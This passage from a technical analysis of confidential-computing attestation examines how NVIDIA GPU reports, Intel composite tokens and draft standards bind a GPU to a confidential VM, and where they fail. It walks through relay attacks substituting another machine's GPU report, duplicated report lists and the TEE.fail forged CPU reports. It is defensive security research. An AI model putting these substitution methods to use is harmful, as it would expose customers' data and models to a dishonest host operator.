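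Gu and colleagues found conflicting accounts of which processor makes the report. NVIDIA's patents attribute it to SEC2, an NVIDIA talk attributes it to the Foundation Security Processor, and the program that answers the driver's SPDM messages runs on the GSP. They argue that the choice between the first two doesn't matter for security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is right for someone who already knows that there is a single chip, but a verifier has only signatures, so it needs to know how the keys are related.

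The driver's code makes a common key likely. It opens the session with the default certificate slot. The data structure that holds the session's state also has a field for an "attestation" certificate chain, which suggests that the driver fetches one chain and uses it for both purposes. But this file doesn't contain the step where the driver passes a chain to the verifier. A header from the same driver, in the source code of the operating system DragonFly BSD, lists separate calls for fetching the GPU's certificate and its report. These public sources don't show whether the verifier always receives the chain that authenticated the session.

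Nobody checks the device's certificate chain when the session opens. SPDM software normally calls a function to validate the certificates, but NVIDIA has replaced it with one that always returns "true". A comment in the code explains that "Verifier is responsible for verifying the certificate chain" and also mentions concerns about compatibility with the SPDM library. The driver therefore agrees on keys with whatever answers on the bus, and whether this was a genuine GPU is left to a later check.

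*lib* (Francis, 2026), a proposed Linux kernel patch, also leaves part of this decision to separate software. The kernel checks that a device's certificate chain is internally correct, uses supported signatures and isn't on a blocklist, but ordinary programs decide whether to trust the root certificate. Another set of Linux patches has the kernel compare the chain with a list of trusted roots. NVIDIA's function does less than either, so the security of the session depends entirely on the later check.

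If the driver does pass on the chain that it used for the session, the later check is enough. The operator on the bus has three options:

| What the operator presents to the driver | Key exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate chain of its own making | Succeeds, because the driver accepts any chain | The verifier rejects the chain, which doesn't lead to NVIDIA's root |
| GPU Y's chain, with the operator's own Diffie-Hellman value | Fails, because the operator can't sign with Y's private key | No session |
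| Nothing of its own; it forwards every message to GPU Y | Succeeds between the driver and Y | The check passes, but only the driver and Y have the keys |

In the last option, the operator relays the whole session, not only the report. This does not expose the data, because the operator sees only encrypted traffic and the work runs on a protected GPU. The customer may still object to the GPU's location.

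The danger would arise if the driver accepted the operator's chain for the session and then fetched a chain again for the verifier. The operator could answer the second request with Y's chain, and every check of the report could then succeed while the operator held the session keys. Nothing in NVIDIA's session code suggests that the driver does this, but a customer has to read the driver to confirm that it doesn't, because the report can't show this.

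### A verifier in the VM and a remote verifier

A verifier that runs inside the confidential VM can benefit from this indirect link. It gets the report through the driver that opened the session, and the operator can't read the memory that holds the verifier and the driver. If the driver is honest and requests the report from the device at the other end of its session, the verifier's result applies to the GPU in use.

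A remote verifier receives a nonce, a chain of certificates and a signed report. It doesn't take part in the SPDM session and can't compare the report with any of the session's keys. It would receive the same kind of evidence from GPU Y as from a GPU properly attached to the VM. The evidence doesn't show whether there is a VM.

Which software collects the report matters more than where the report is checked. If trusted code in the VM collects it, any machine can verify it without weakening its link to the session. With NVIDIA's remote service, for example, the software development kit can run in the VM, collect the evidence from the driver and send it to the service. The service then checks the signature and measurements, while the kit and driver must ensure that the evidence comes from the right GPU. A local verifier avoids depending on an outside service, but Nertney notes that without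 a network connection it may use stale information about revoked certificates.

The customer is outside the VM in either case and has to find out what software is running in it. CENSUS built a working example for its tests:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the confidential VM.
2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate, and returns a CPU report with the nonce and the certificate's hash in the report data field.
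3. The client checks the CPU report, including its measurements, and connects to the server over HTTPS, making sure that the server uses the same certificate.
4. The server draws a nonce of its own for the GPU. It confirms that the protected mode is on, that the GPU isn't in development mode and that the GPU is ready, and then runs the GPU attestation.
5. The server returns a signed token with the result, and the client validates it and applies its policy.
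6. The client uploads its workload through the same server.

In this design the client relies on the server to generate a new nonce, send it to the right GPU and return the matching result. The evidence that the server did this comes from the CPU report, whose measurements are supposed to show that the VM runs known code, and not from the GPU's signature. CENSUS chained the CPU and GPU results by hand because Intel's combined service did not yet work in Google's cloud.

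### Measuring the driver

All of this assumes an honest driver, and the GPU report can't confirm that. The report contains the driver's version, and NVIDIA publishes a file of reference hashes for each driver release, but a match with those hashes doesn't show that the kernel driver is unmodified. In a 2025 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the comparison still succeeded after they had compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module. According to the reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

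CENSUS reached the same conclusion and warned that a malicious driver could tamper with the SPDM session or its cryptography. The driver negotiates the master secret, and Gu and colleagues found that it also passes session keys to CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs. A malicious driver could copy those keys to the operator. It could also send the customer's work unencrypted to GPU X while forwarding the nonce over the network to GPU Y, and the verifier would still receive a valid report.

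The operator can't directly edit the driver in the memory of a running confidential VM, but may be able to supply or alter the disk from which the VM loads it. The customer therefore needs evidence about the driver's code, which only the CPU report can provide. Intel says the CPU's protected environment supplies the measurements needed to establish trust in the GPU.

This is hard because a CPU report covers only the early stages of the VM's start-up, and Linux usually loads the driver later, from a file. Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot, with which the VM loads only GPU drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. That blocks a driver like the forum developer's modified module, but it allows any signed version. CENSUS suggests two Linux mechanisms, IMA and dm-verity. IMA hashes files as the system uses them and can record the hashes. With dm-verity, the kernel checks each block it reads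 from a disk against a tree of hashes, so a measurement of the top hash covers the whole disk.

CENSUS's test machines show how easily a driver can go unmeasured. A script installed the drivers when each VM first booted, so measuring only the firmware and kernel would not have covered them. CENSUS separately tried to predict the values an Ubuntu VM would record in Intel's measurement registers. Several registers matched exactly, but others stayed at zero because the boot method never wrote to them. If nothing extends a register when a driver loads, the CPU report contains no record of the driver.

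With a suitable VM image, the customer can reason as follows:

1. The CPU report is genuine, and its measurements show a VM that loads only the expected driver.
2. That driver opens a session with a device and requests the GPU report from the same device.
3. The GPU report shows that this device is a genuine GPU in its protected mode.
4. The driver encrypts the customer's data with that session's keys, so only this GPU can decrypt it.

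No signature covers the second step. The customer accepts it based on what the driver's code does, so the first step has to identify that code exactly.

### The READY state

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* describe READY as a state in which the GPU accepts client requests. A GPU in protected mode does not enter this state automatically after attestation. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its attestation software, the user or the system that manages the machine must set it explicitly, with one command.

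CENSUS had to give this command after every reboot. It found that NVIDIA does not define the state technically and that the attestation report doesn't reflect it. CENSUS still considered the state a practical safeguard because it blocks programs until someone has set up the environment.

The GPU requires the command but doesn't check why it was given. A setup guide from Alibaba Cloud puts the command in the service that starts one of NVIDIA's background programs, so the GPU becomes ready whenever that service starts, whether or not a verifier has approved the GPU. CENSUS's test server also expected the GPU to be ready before it ran the attestation. The software in the VM therefore has to follow the procedure that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, in which programs run only after attestation succeeds, because the GPU doesn't enforce it.

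A remote customer can't tell from the GPU report whether the GPU was already accepting work when it signed, or whether anyone had checked it first. The CPU report can provide this assurance if it covers start-up code that sets the READY state only after a verifier in the VM has accepted the GPU. The same code has to hold back the customer's data until the verifier accepts the GPU, because a fake device on the bus would accept work without a READY command.

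## Combining CPU and GPU reports into one result

A customer relying on a confidential GPU needs both a CPU report and a GPU report. The two come from different manufacturers, each with its own format, certificates and reference values. In composite attestation, a service checks both and returns one result for the VM and its GPUs. Whether that result proves that the VM and the GPUs work together depends on what connected the reports before they reached the service.

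### How Intel's service produces its token

Intel Trust Authority offers composite attestation for TDX VMs with NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs. The customer gets back a token, a signed list of statements, called claims, about the devices. Intel documents the process roughly as follows:

1. Intel's client library requests a CPU report in the VM. It hashes a nonce, together with any extra data that the caller supplies, and puts the hash in the report data field.
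2. The library asks NVIDIA's driver for a report and a certificate chain from each GPU.
3. The library sends all this evidence to Intel's service in one request.
4. Intel's service checks the CPU report and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote verifier.
5. NVIDIA's verifier checks the GPU reports and returns a signed token of its own.
6. Intel's service checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's token, copies the claims into a larger token, and signs that.

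If NVIDIA's verifier is down, Intel issues no token. Intel's service can use a local verifier for step 5, but that verifier still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who described the original design for Intel and NVIDIA, wanted to spare application developers this work. A program calls one function, collectCompositeToken(), and receives a signed token containing separate CPU and GPU tokens.

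The CPU and GPU evidence stays separate until step 3. By default, Intel's library puts nothing from the GPU into the report data field, and the GPU receives only a nonce. Neither device signs the request that combines their reports. Intel's signature therefore proves that its service received valid evidence from a VM and from some GPUs in the same request. Intel is right that this is more secure than checking the GPU alone, because it adds evidence about the VM's software. However, that evidence doesn't show which GPU is attached to the VM.

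### The sample token

Intel publishes a sample composite token, valid for five minutes, with a "tdx" part for the CPU and VM and an "nvgpu" part for the GPUs. These are the fields most relevant to a relay:

| Field | Part | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| tdx_mrtd | CPU | The initial contents of the VM |
| tdx_rtmr0 to tdx_rtmr3 | CPU | What the VM recorded as it started and ran |
| platform_instance_id | CPU | The physical computer |
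| tdx_report_data | CPU | The nonce and any extra data, as a hash |
| attester_runtime_data | CPU | The nonce and a public key, in readable form |
| ueid | GPU | The individual GPU |
| hwmodel | GPU | The chip design, here GB100, a Blackwell chip |
| eat_nonce | GPU | The nonce that the GPU signed |
| submods | GPU | NVIDIA's detailed results for each GPU, as hashes |

The fields identify a particular computer and particular GPUs, but none of them establishes that those GPUs are in that computer. The hashes in "submods" come closest. They tie the overall result from NVIDIA's verifier to its separate set of claims for each device, which connects the GPU results to one another but not to the CPU.

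In the sample, both GPUs signed the same nonce, a long hexadecimal number, but the nonce in the CPU part is "aaaaa". This is obviously a placeholder, so the mismatch isn't evidence of how the real service behaves. However, Intel classifies eat_nonce as informational and advises customers not to use it in their policies, the rules by which they accept or reject a token.

A valid token can still report problems. The sample's CPU part lists the processor's security updates as "OutOfDate" and includes six Intel security advisories. The customer has to decide in their policy whether that is acceptable.

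Because nothing ties the CPU and GPU reports together, an operator may be able to combine reports outside the VM. Suppose the VM runs the expected software, which gives a CPU report to anyone who sends a nonce and leaves the GPU check to Intel's service. Suppose also that the operator has connected its own program to the bus where the GPU should be.

1. The operator passes the nonce to the VM and gets a genuine CPU report that covers the VM's public key.
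2. It forwards the same nonce to GPU Y, the protected GPU in another machine, and gets a genuine GPU report.
3. It sends both reports to Intel's service and receives a token in which the checks on both parts succeed.
4. The company accepts the token and encrypts its decryption key with the VM's public key.
5. The VM decrypts the weights, and its driver sends them to the operator's program.

NVIDIA's driver opens a session with whatever device responds on the bus and relies on a later check to reject an impostor. In this attack, that check examines Y. Intel's documentation describes nothing that would stop this substitution. It allows the GPU to be "local or remote", so the service has no basis for rejecting a report because it came from another computer. The attack would fail against a VM that attests its own GPU before using it.

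### Three ways to join the reports

Designers have three main ways to connect a GPU report to a CPU report:

| Link between the reports | What a verifier can conclude | Would GPU Y's report pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The same nonce in both | Both devices signed after the verifier chose the nonce | Yes, because the operator can forward the nonce to Y |
| A hash of the GPU report in the report data field | Software in the VM had this GPU report when it requested the CPU report | Yes, if that software accepts GPU reports from elsewhere |
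| Measured code that requests the report only from its own GPU | The report comes from the device that the VM's driver uses | No, if the CPU report is genuine and its measurements cover the driver |

A shared nonce prevents an operator from pairing a new CPU report with an old GPU report. The operator could also derive the GPU's nonce from the CPU report, so that the GPU signs something specific to the VM. This doesn't prevent a relay, because a GPU in another machine will sign that value like any other.

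In the other direction, the CPU signs a statement about the GPU by putting a hash in the report data field. The field has only 64 bytes, too few for a GPU report with its 64 measurement records. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's equivalent of TDX, describes the usual solution, which is to put only the hash of a longer document in the field and send the document to the verifier separately.

The cloud platform Targon uses this method on computers that belong to anonymous strangers. As Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe it, each VM starts from an encrypted disk image with NVIDIA's drivers already installed. Targon calculates the VM's correct start-up measurements in advance. A key broker releases the disk's key only to a VM that matches them, which is meant to stop the computer's owner from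 altering the drivers. About every 72 minutes, the VM also proves its state again:

1. A validator, one of several independent checkers in Targon's network, sends a nonce.
2. Software in the VM attests the GPUs with NVIDIA's tools and collects the results and other details about the machine.
3. It binds these results into the user data of a new CPU report.
4. The validator forwards the CPU report and the accompanying data to the key broker, which has Intel check the CPU report.
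5. The key broker compares the VM's measurements with the expected values and validates NVIDIA's results.

Targon gives the machine work only if every check succeeds. The hash prevents the substitution described above, because replacing the GPU report on its way to the verifier would produce a mismatch. But the hash can't show how the report got into the VM. If the VM's software accepted Y's report over the network and hashed it, the CPU would sign that hash. Targon therefore also depends on the encrypted disk and the start-up measurements, which are supposed to guarantee that the software gets the report from its own GPU. Patidar and colleagues assume that owners of different computers may collude, which is one way for an operator to get access to Y, but their list of attacks and defences covers replayed reports but not relayed ones.

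Another design has the same limitation. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a draft from Microsoft and NVIDIA, proposes that a server's security chip sign one token containing a hash of the evidence from each device. Untrusted software gathers the evidence and chooses which hashes the chip signs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the signature doesn't show that the collection was complete or that each report has the right label, and that the format doesn't prevent relays on the bus. The draft is meant for server operators and explicitly leaves out attestation by tenants.

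Azure's virtual TPM, a simulated security chip that signs measurements of a VM's operating system, has a stronger link to the CPU report. According to Intel, the runtime data in the VM's CPU report contains the key that endorses the virtual TPM's evidence. A verifier can follow the CPU's signature to that key, then use the key to check the TPM's evidence. Software could similarly put a GPU's public attestation key in the report data field, but the verifier would still have to trust that software to pick the right GPU.

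The third method deals with this by making the software's behaviour part of the evidence. *EnclaveX* (2026), which combines TDX with NVIDIA's H100-generation GPUs, challenges the GPU from inside the confidential VM. CENSUS's test server also attested the GPU from inside the VM. The relay fails if the operator can't change the code that sends the nonce and if the driver that receives it uses the same device for the session and the report. The method's security then depends on the CPU report, so an operator who can forge one can defeat this method too, as the TEE.fail attack showed.

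Customers can use Intel's existing tools to combine the last two methods. The client library accepts extra data for the report data field and repeats it in the token. Measured code could request a report from each of its own GPUs, then supply the GPUs' identifiers as the extra data. The customer would compare these identifiers with the ueid values in the GPU part of the token and reject the token if they differed. The operator could then no longer replace the GPU report outside the VM.

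### The draft standard from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA

A company that uses several verifiers currently has to interpret several token formats. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for TDX VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA wrote the proposal, which the IETF has not adopted. It builds on a more general IETF draft, *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), which defines how a verifier records its conclusions about one or more attesters.

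The token has one part for the CPU, one for the VM's operating system and one for each GPU. Each part has a status, such as "affirming", and the token has an overall status. According to a note in the draft, the current preference is to set the overall status to the lowest status among the parts.

In this format, the relying party should release secrets only when the verifier has established that all the components are trustworthy and bound to each other. By contrast, Intel's existing documentation includes a token in which one GPU passes and another fails, and suggests that the customer look at each result and decide which GPUs to use or take offline.

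Kostal and colleagues also assume that the VM's set of GPUs never changes. The token describes the machine only when the evidence was collected, so any later change, such as attaching another GPU, "must be blocked". The draft doesn't specify who should block it. The host operator controls which devices the VM can reach, so the VM's own software would have to refuse a new GPU. The existing session keys don't help it do this, because a new GPU can open its own session.

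The relying party encrypts its secrets with a temporary public key that the verifier takes from the VM's evidence. After the VM decrypts them, its software decides which GPU receives them. It therefore matters a great deal to the customer whether the GPU described in the token is the one attached to the VM.

The draft has a claim for this, ear_all_submods_bound, which records whether all the components in the token are "provably bound to each other". A verifier may omit the claim or set it to "true", "false" or "unknown". The May 2026 revision doesn't explain how a verifier should choose the value. The July revision renames many of the claims about the VM but keeps the same definition and adds no procedure.

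The sample token in the July revision gives the value as "true", but nothing in the other fields supports it. The sample omits the draft's optional claim for a nonce that all parts share, and the GPU part's nonce doesn't appear elsewhere in the token. The GPU's model decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, but its measurements are for a GB100, a Blackwell chip. Somebody probably assembled the sample by hand, so its "true" is no evidence that a verifier can establish the binding.

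Without a procedure, one verifier could write "true" because two nonces match, and another because measured code obtained the GPU report from its own device. A relay would get past the verifier that compares nonces, and the customer couldn't tell from the token which check was used. Customers would have to ask each verifier what it checks. They should also treat "unknown" or a missing claim as a failure, which the all-or-nothing rule implies but the draft never states. Checking only the overall status isn't enough, because the draft defines it as a summary of the individual appraisals and doesn't mention binding.

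Another claim, ear_nvidia_purpose, records why somebody asked the GPU for a report. In the sample, the purpose is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", the mode in which encrypted data passes through memory that the host can read. Requests can come from a driver inside a VM or from the data centre's management system outside it, so the claim lets a relying party reject a result from a routine infrastructure check that somebody presents as evidence about a customer's VM. This removes one source of borrowed reports, but a report from Y would still have the right purpose, because Y is a normal confidential GPU attached to someone else's VM.

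### Lists of up to eight GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request, and *Attest GPU V3*, NVIDIA's interface to its verifier, takes one nonce and a list of reports with their certificates. Intel's token labels the results "GPU-0", "GPU-1" and so on, but these names apply only within the token. Each GPU's identity is in the ueid field.

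Because every GPU in the list signs the same nonce, an operator with one protected GPU could copy its report into all eight places. Each copy would have a valid signature, a matching nonce and correct measurements. Intel's library collects one report from each GPU it finds, but an operator who writes the list without the library can still include duplicates. Neither Intel's nor NVIDIA's documentation mentions a check for duplicates, and Intel's sample policies don't include one. The policy titled "Check per-GPU hardware identity" compares only the GPU's model and driver version, which thousands of GPUs could share.

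An operator could also leave a GPU out of the request. If a VM has eight GPUs and the request covers seven, the overall result can still be "true", because it summarises only those seven.

A policy can prevent both copied reports and reports relayed from unexpected GPUs by collecting the ueid values and requiring them to match a set of eight expected identifiers. Since the list can't have more than eight entries, each expected GPU must appear exactly once. Checking only for eight different identifiers would rule out copies, but an operator with eight protected GPUs elsewhere could still relay all of their reports.

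The customer therefore has to learn which GPUs to expect from someone other than the operator. A list of every GPU the provider owns isn't enough, because Y may be one of them. The list has to match GPUs to a particular computer, which the CPU part identifies with platform_instance_id. Sun and colleagues similarly pair labels such as "env.gpu.0" with expected device identities. They note that without a trusted list of these pairs, their format can't detect when one device is swapped for another.

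The GPUs' own connections can provide further evidence. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier* describes the company's Protected PCIe mode, in which a single confidential VM gets all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitches that connect them. The GPUs exchange data over these connections unencrypted to improve performance. The draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA doesn't cover this arrangement because it assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with each other.

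NVIDIA's tool for this mode attests the eight GPUs and then the four switches, and checks that they are connected as expected before it sets the GPUs to READY. A GPU's claims can include identifiers for its links to switches, and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has a matching optional field for a switch's links to GPUs. A verifier that compares the two should be able to detect a single GPU report relayed from another server, because its links would lead to the wrong switches. These identifiers don't identify the CPU or the VM, though, so an operator with a second complete server could relay all twelve reports from it.

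## TEE.fail: a GPU report from another computer accepted

The relay through GPU Y fooled a company that checked only the GPU report. A more careful customer also checks the CPU report, which should show that honest software in a confidential VM requested the GPU report from its own GPU. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small firm disclosed an attack that got past both checks. They used a GPU report from a different computer "as if it were our own" while the workload ran without hardware protection. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general name for protected environments such as confidential VMs.

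The researchers had first used physical access to a server, and equipment that cost less than $1,000, to compromise the report-signing capability of its Intel processor. They could then put anything in a CPU report and sign it on any computer. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey of the aftermath, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual notes that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

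### What users would have seen

The GPU demonstration targeted software built on dstack, Phala's open-source toolkit for running packaged applications inside TDX VMs. According to Chuang and colleagues, forged CPU reports break the guarantees of every application that relies on dstack. They demonstrated the GPU relay on two such applications, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran unprotected.

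An ordinary user could not have noticed this. dstack's developers invite people to try a chat service, RedPill, where clicking a shield icon verifies the reports from Intel and NVIDIA. If the operator of such a service used this attack, both checks would succeed and the operator could read every prompt and answer.

According to Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026), the company's Trust Center, a page for checking deployments, had displayed GPU attestation data without verifying NVIDIA's certificate chain. An operator might have been able to deceive someone viewing the page without having a genuine GPU, because the page did not distinguish real data from invented data.

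### Why the attackers didn't need to break the GPU

The attack required no NVIDIA key. The GPU in the other computer signed a truthful report, as GPU Y did. The forged CPU report did the rest, because it removed the protection that the customer would otherwise get from combining the two reports:

| What the customer checks | Relay with an honest CPU report | Relay with a forged CPU report |
|---|---|---|
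| Both reports contain the same nonce | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The report data field contains a hash of the GPU report | Succeeds only if the VM's software accepts GPU reports from elsewhere | Succeeds, because the attacker writes the hash of Y's report |
| The measurements match code that queries its own GPU | Fails | Succeeds, because the attacker writes the expected measurements |
| The GPU's identifier is on a list for that computer | Fails unless Y is on the list | Fails unless Y is on the list |

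The last check survives because the attacker still can't sign as a different GPU.

A more detailed GPU report would not have been enough. If NVIDIA's GPUs also signed a hash of their session with the driver, the customer would have to compare that hash with the VM's copy, which would arrive in the CPU report. An attacker who can forge the CPU report would copy the hash from Y's report into the forged one.

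The forged CPU report, not the relay, exposed the data. It lets an attacker pass off an ordinary program as the VM and read that program's memory. Because data reaches the VM before the GPU, the attacker gets it even if a protected GPU then does the work. The borrowed GPU report only let a machine without a working confidential GPU pass as one that had it.

An attacker might not have to forge the CPU report. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM, not the key that signs AMD's reports. An operator who obtained the private key of a VM's encrypted connection this way could impersonate the VM to its clients and relay its genuine CPU report, as Weinhold and colleagues warned.

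### Whether an intact VM would stop the relay

An operator who can't forge a CPU report can't pass off an ordinary program as the VM or alter the VM's measured software unnoticed. The remaining substitution that could get past Intel's composite service is to put the operator's own program on the bus and supply Y's report from outside the VM.

The attack fails if the VM's own measured code checks the GPU before the VM accepts any customer data, and if the driver gets the report from the device with which it opened its session.

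COCOON, a network where clients send AI work to other people's machines, includes this step. According to COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, the VM checks the GPU's signature, certificates, measurements and nonce when it boots, and does not start if verification fails, for example because the GPU's start-up firmware is outdated. The certificate that the VM shows to clients doesn't yet include the result, so they must infer from the VM's measurements that the check took place. Running the check inside the VM protects against a relay. COCOON credits NVIDIA's signature with preventing a host from faking GPU attestation, but Y's signature is also valid.

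dstack left this to its users. In January 2026, Rahul Saxena of Bluethroat Labs reported several flaws in how dstack verified reports, and Phala acknowledged that the platform had not enforced any binding between CPU and GPU. A relay might therefore have worked even against an intact dstack VM if the application's developer hadn't added a GPU check.

Phala rated this flaw "low". In its fix, the Trust Center sends a nonce and uses NVIDIA's service to verify the GPU. This would catch invented data but not a report relayed from Y. In February 2026 Phala was still planning to check the GPU's protected mode when the VM boots. That check would need to include a signed report, since a fake device on the bus could falsely indicate that the mode is on.

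Phala rated another of Saxena's findings "critical". Its library for checking CPU reports did not check that Intel had authorised the program that signed them, so a verifier could have accepted reports from an unauthorised signer. That check is now mandatory. Phala found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

The measured code also has to keep the operator out, because an operator with a remote login has little need for a relay. *Is private inference real yet?*, an audit of private AI services, reports that on 5 May 2026 every Phala model on RedPill started from a development version of dstack that gave the operator such a login. The login was part of what the CPU measured, so the CPU report was accurate and no check on the client's side could fix this.

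### How the chip makers responded

Intel and AMD published notices on 28 October 2025. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and keeps its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

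Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the weakness with a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions without replacing the chip. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. An older version of SGX for PCs resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* mentions advisories from those two companies but none from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, but that isn't relevant here because nobody tampered with a GPU.

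The chip makers had not hidden this limit. Months before the disclosure, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that confidential VMs do not protect against physical attacks, so deployments rely on a trusted cloud provider. They added that an attestation report does not identify that provider. Customers who adopt confidential computing to avoid trusting the host operator therefore still have to trust the operator to guard the machine.

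### How the affected projects responded

Phala (2025) told customers of its own cloud that they "remain fully protected" and didn't need to act. It argued that nobody can carry out the attack remotely and that its servers are in data centres with biometric entry and video surveillance. It also conceded that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. Phala's reassurance doesn't cover other hosts, and anyone can run dstack on their own TDX server.

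After WireTap, a related attack on SGX, was disclosed in September 2025, Phala declared dstack unaffected because it isn't based on SGX. That reasoning did not cover the later TEE.fail attack, which affects TDX, and dstack runs on TDX.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. Flashbots, the research company that develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had used a non-production instance in a lab. In the real network, Flashbots allows only approved operators in vetted clouds and checks their IP addresses against a list. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the approval process and the address list to exclude a forger whose attestation report would pass.

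Secret Labs, which runs AI services in confidential VMs, argued that outside attackers would gain nothing unless they could redirect users' traffic to a fake server, and that the necessary physical access is "effectively impossible in a data center". The traffic argument holds for outsiders but not for the host operator, who already receives it. The access argument holds only if the operator is honest or its staff are closely watched.

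### Networks open to any operator

The chip makers designed these products for data centres, where a known company controls physical access. Many blockchain projects instead wanted what Chuang and colleagues describe as "permissionless" networks, which any machine can join from any location by presenting a valid attestation report. NEAR AI, for example, described its software for running AI on TDX and NVIDIA GPUs as "permissionless and hardware agnostic".

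Chip makers assume that their hardware is physically guarded, but attestation reports can't confirm this. Flashbots calls this mismatch the "physical-access gap" and warns that it leaves room for relay attacks. In an open network, the chip makers are relying on a stranger to guard the hardware, and that stranger may be the attacker.

Projects had often dismissed physical attacks as laboratory exercises that required expensive equipment, and earlier research put the cost at around $170,000. TEE.fail costs much less, which weakens that argument, especially for networks where an attacker can benefit many times from one success. All validators on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep smart contracts private, share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

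*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that admitting more operators affects correctness and secrecy differently. If many operators run the same computation, one honest operator can reveal that another has returned a wrong answer. But each additional operator that holds a secret could leak it. A user who wants a private answer from an AI model gains nothing from the honesty of operators who didn't receive the prompt.

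The WireTap paper had already recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls on operators beyond requiring a valid report or added them afterwards. Some of these networks check who owns a machine and where it is.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker using only software can obtain the root secret behind the report-signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. An operator of such a server could then forge CPU reports without opening the case, so guards and cameras in the data centre wouldn't prevent this forgery.

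## Device binding in hardware: TDISP and trusted device assignment

On an H100, NVIDIA's driver opens the session with the GPU, and the customer has to trust that the driver requests the GPU report from the same device. On newer server processors, the CPU's firmware can instead open the session, set up encryption on the bus and keep a hash of the evidence the device sent. The VM can then check the evidence against that hash before it lets the device read its memory.

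The standard for trusted device assignment is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), from PCI-SIG, the industry body for the PCIe bus. Intel's implementation is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

### Staging buffers and direct access

A confidential VM has private memory, which only the VM can read, and shared memory, which the host and its devices can read too. Intel's *TDX Connect Architecture Specification* (2025) explains that the processor trusts no PCIe device by default and so keeps all of them out of private memory. An H100 therefore gets its data through a bounce buffer in shared memory.

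With this arrangement, software has to decide what to encrypt. Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of data path between an H100 and its VM, with different keys and different gaps in protection. On the path that carries commands to the GPU's resource manager, the host can alter the pointers that mark each side's place in the queue. The operator can't read the commands, but might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder them. On another path, Gu and colleagues found that large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so transfer times could reveal how much data the VM is moving.

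With direct access, the GPU reads and writes private memory itself, and hardware encrypts the traffic on the bus. The driver no longer has to copy data through shared memory, so Nertney and Mandakolathur expect better performance. AMD's white paper *AMD SEV-TIO* (2023) adds that host software can observe less of the traffic. The queue pointers could also stay in private memory, where the operator cannot access them.

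Accepting an impostor device can do more damage when the device has direct access, though. An impostor behind a bounce buffer gets only what the driver sends it, but with direct access it could read any private memory that the VM has opened to it.

### How a VM accepts a device

TDISP requires one trusted component on the CPU side and another in the device. Intel's CPU-side component is the TDX module, the software that isolates confidential VMs from the hypervisor. AMD's is its Secure Processor, a small separate processor in the same chip. The host assigns devices to VMs in units called interfaces, and an interface can be an entire device or one of several virtual devices on the same card.

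Intel's sequence runs as follows:

1. The host asks the TDX module to connect to the device. The module performs the SPDM handshake, fetching the device's certificates on the way, and then requests signed measurements through the new session. The host carries the messages between the module and a mailbox on the device.
2. The TDX module combines the certificates, the signed measurement record and details of the session in one document. It gives the document to the host and keeps a SHA-384 hash of it.
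3. The module generates random 256-bit keys, loads them into the CPU's PCIe port and sends them to the device through the SPDM session. Both ends use them for IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), the PCIe standard for encrypting the bus.
4. The VM first sees the device as an ordinary, unprotected one. If the VM's software wants to use it as a trusted device, it asks the host to bind it. The TDX module then tells the device to lock its configuration and send an interface report, which lists settings such as the address ranges of its registers. The module keeps a hash of this report as well.
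5. The host passes the document and the interface report to the VM. The VM hashes both and asks the TDX module to compare the results with the stored hashes.
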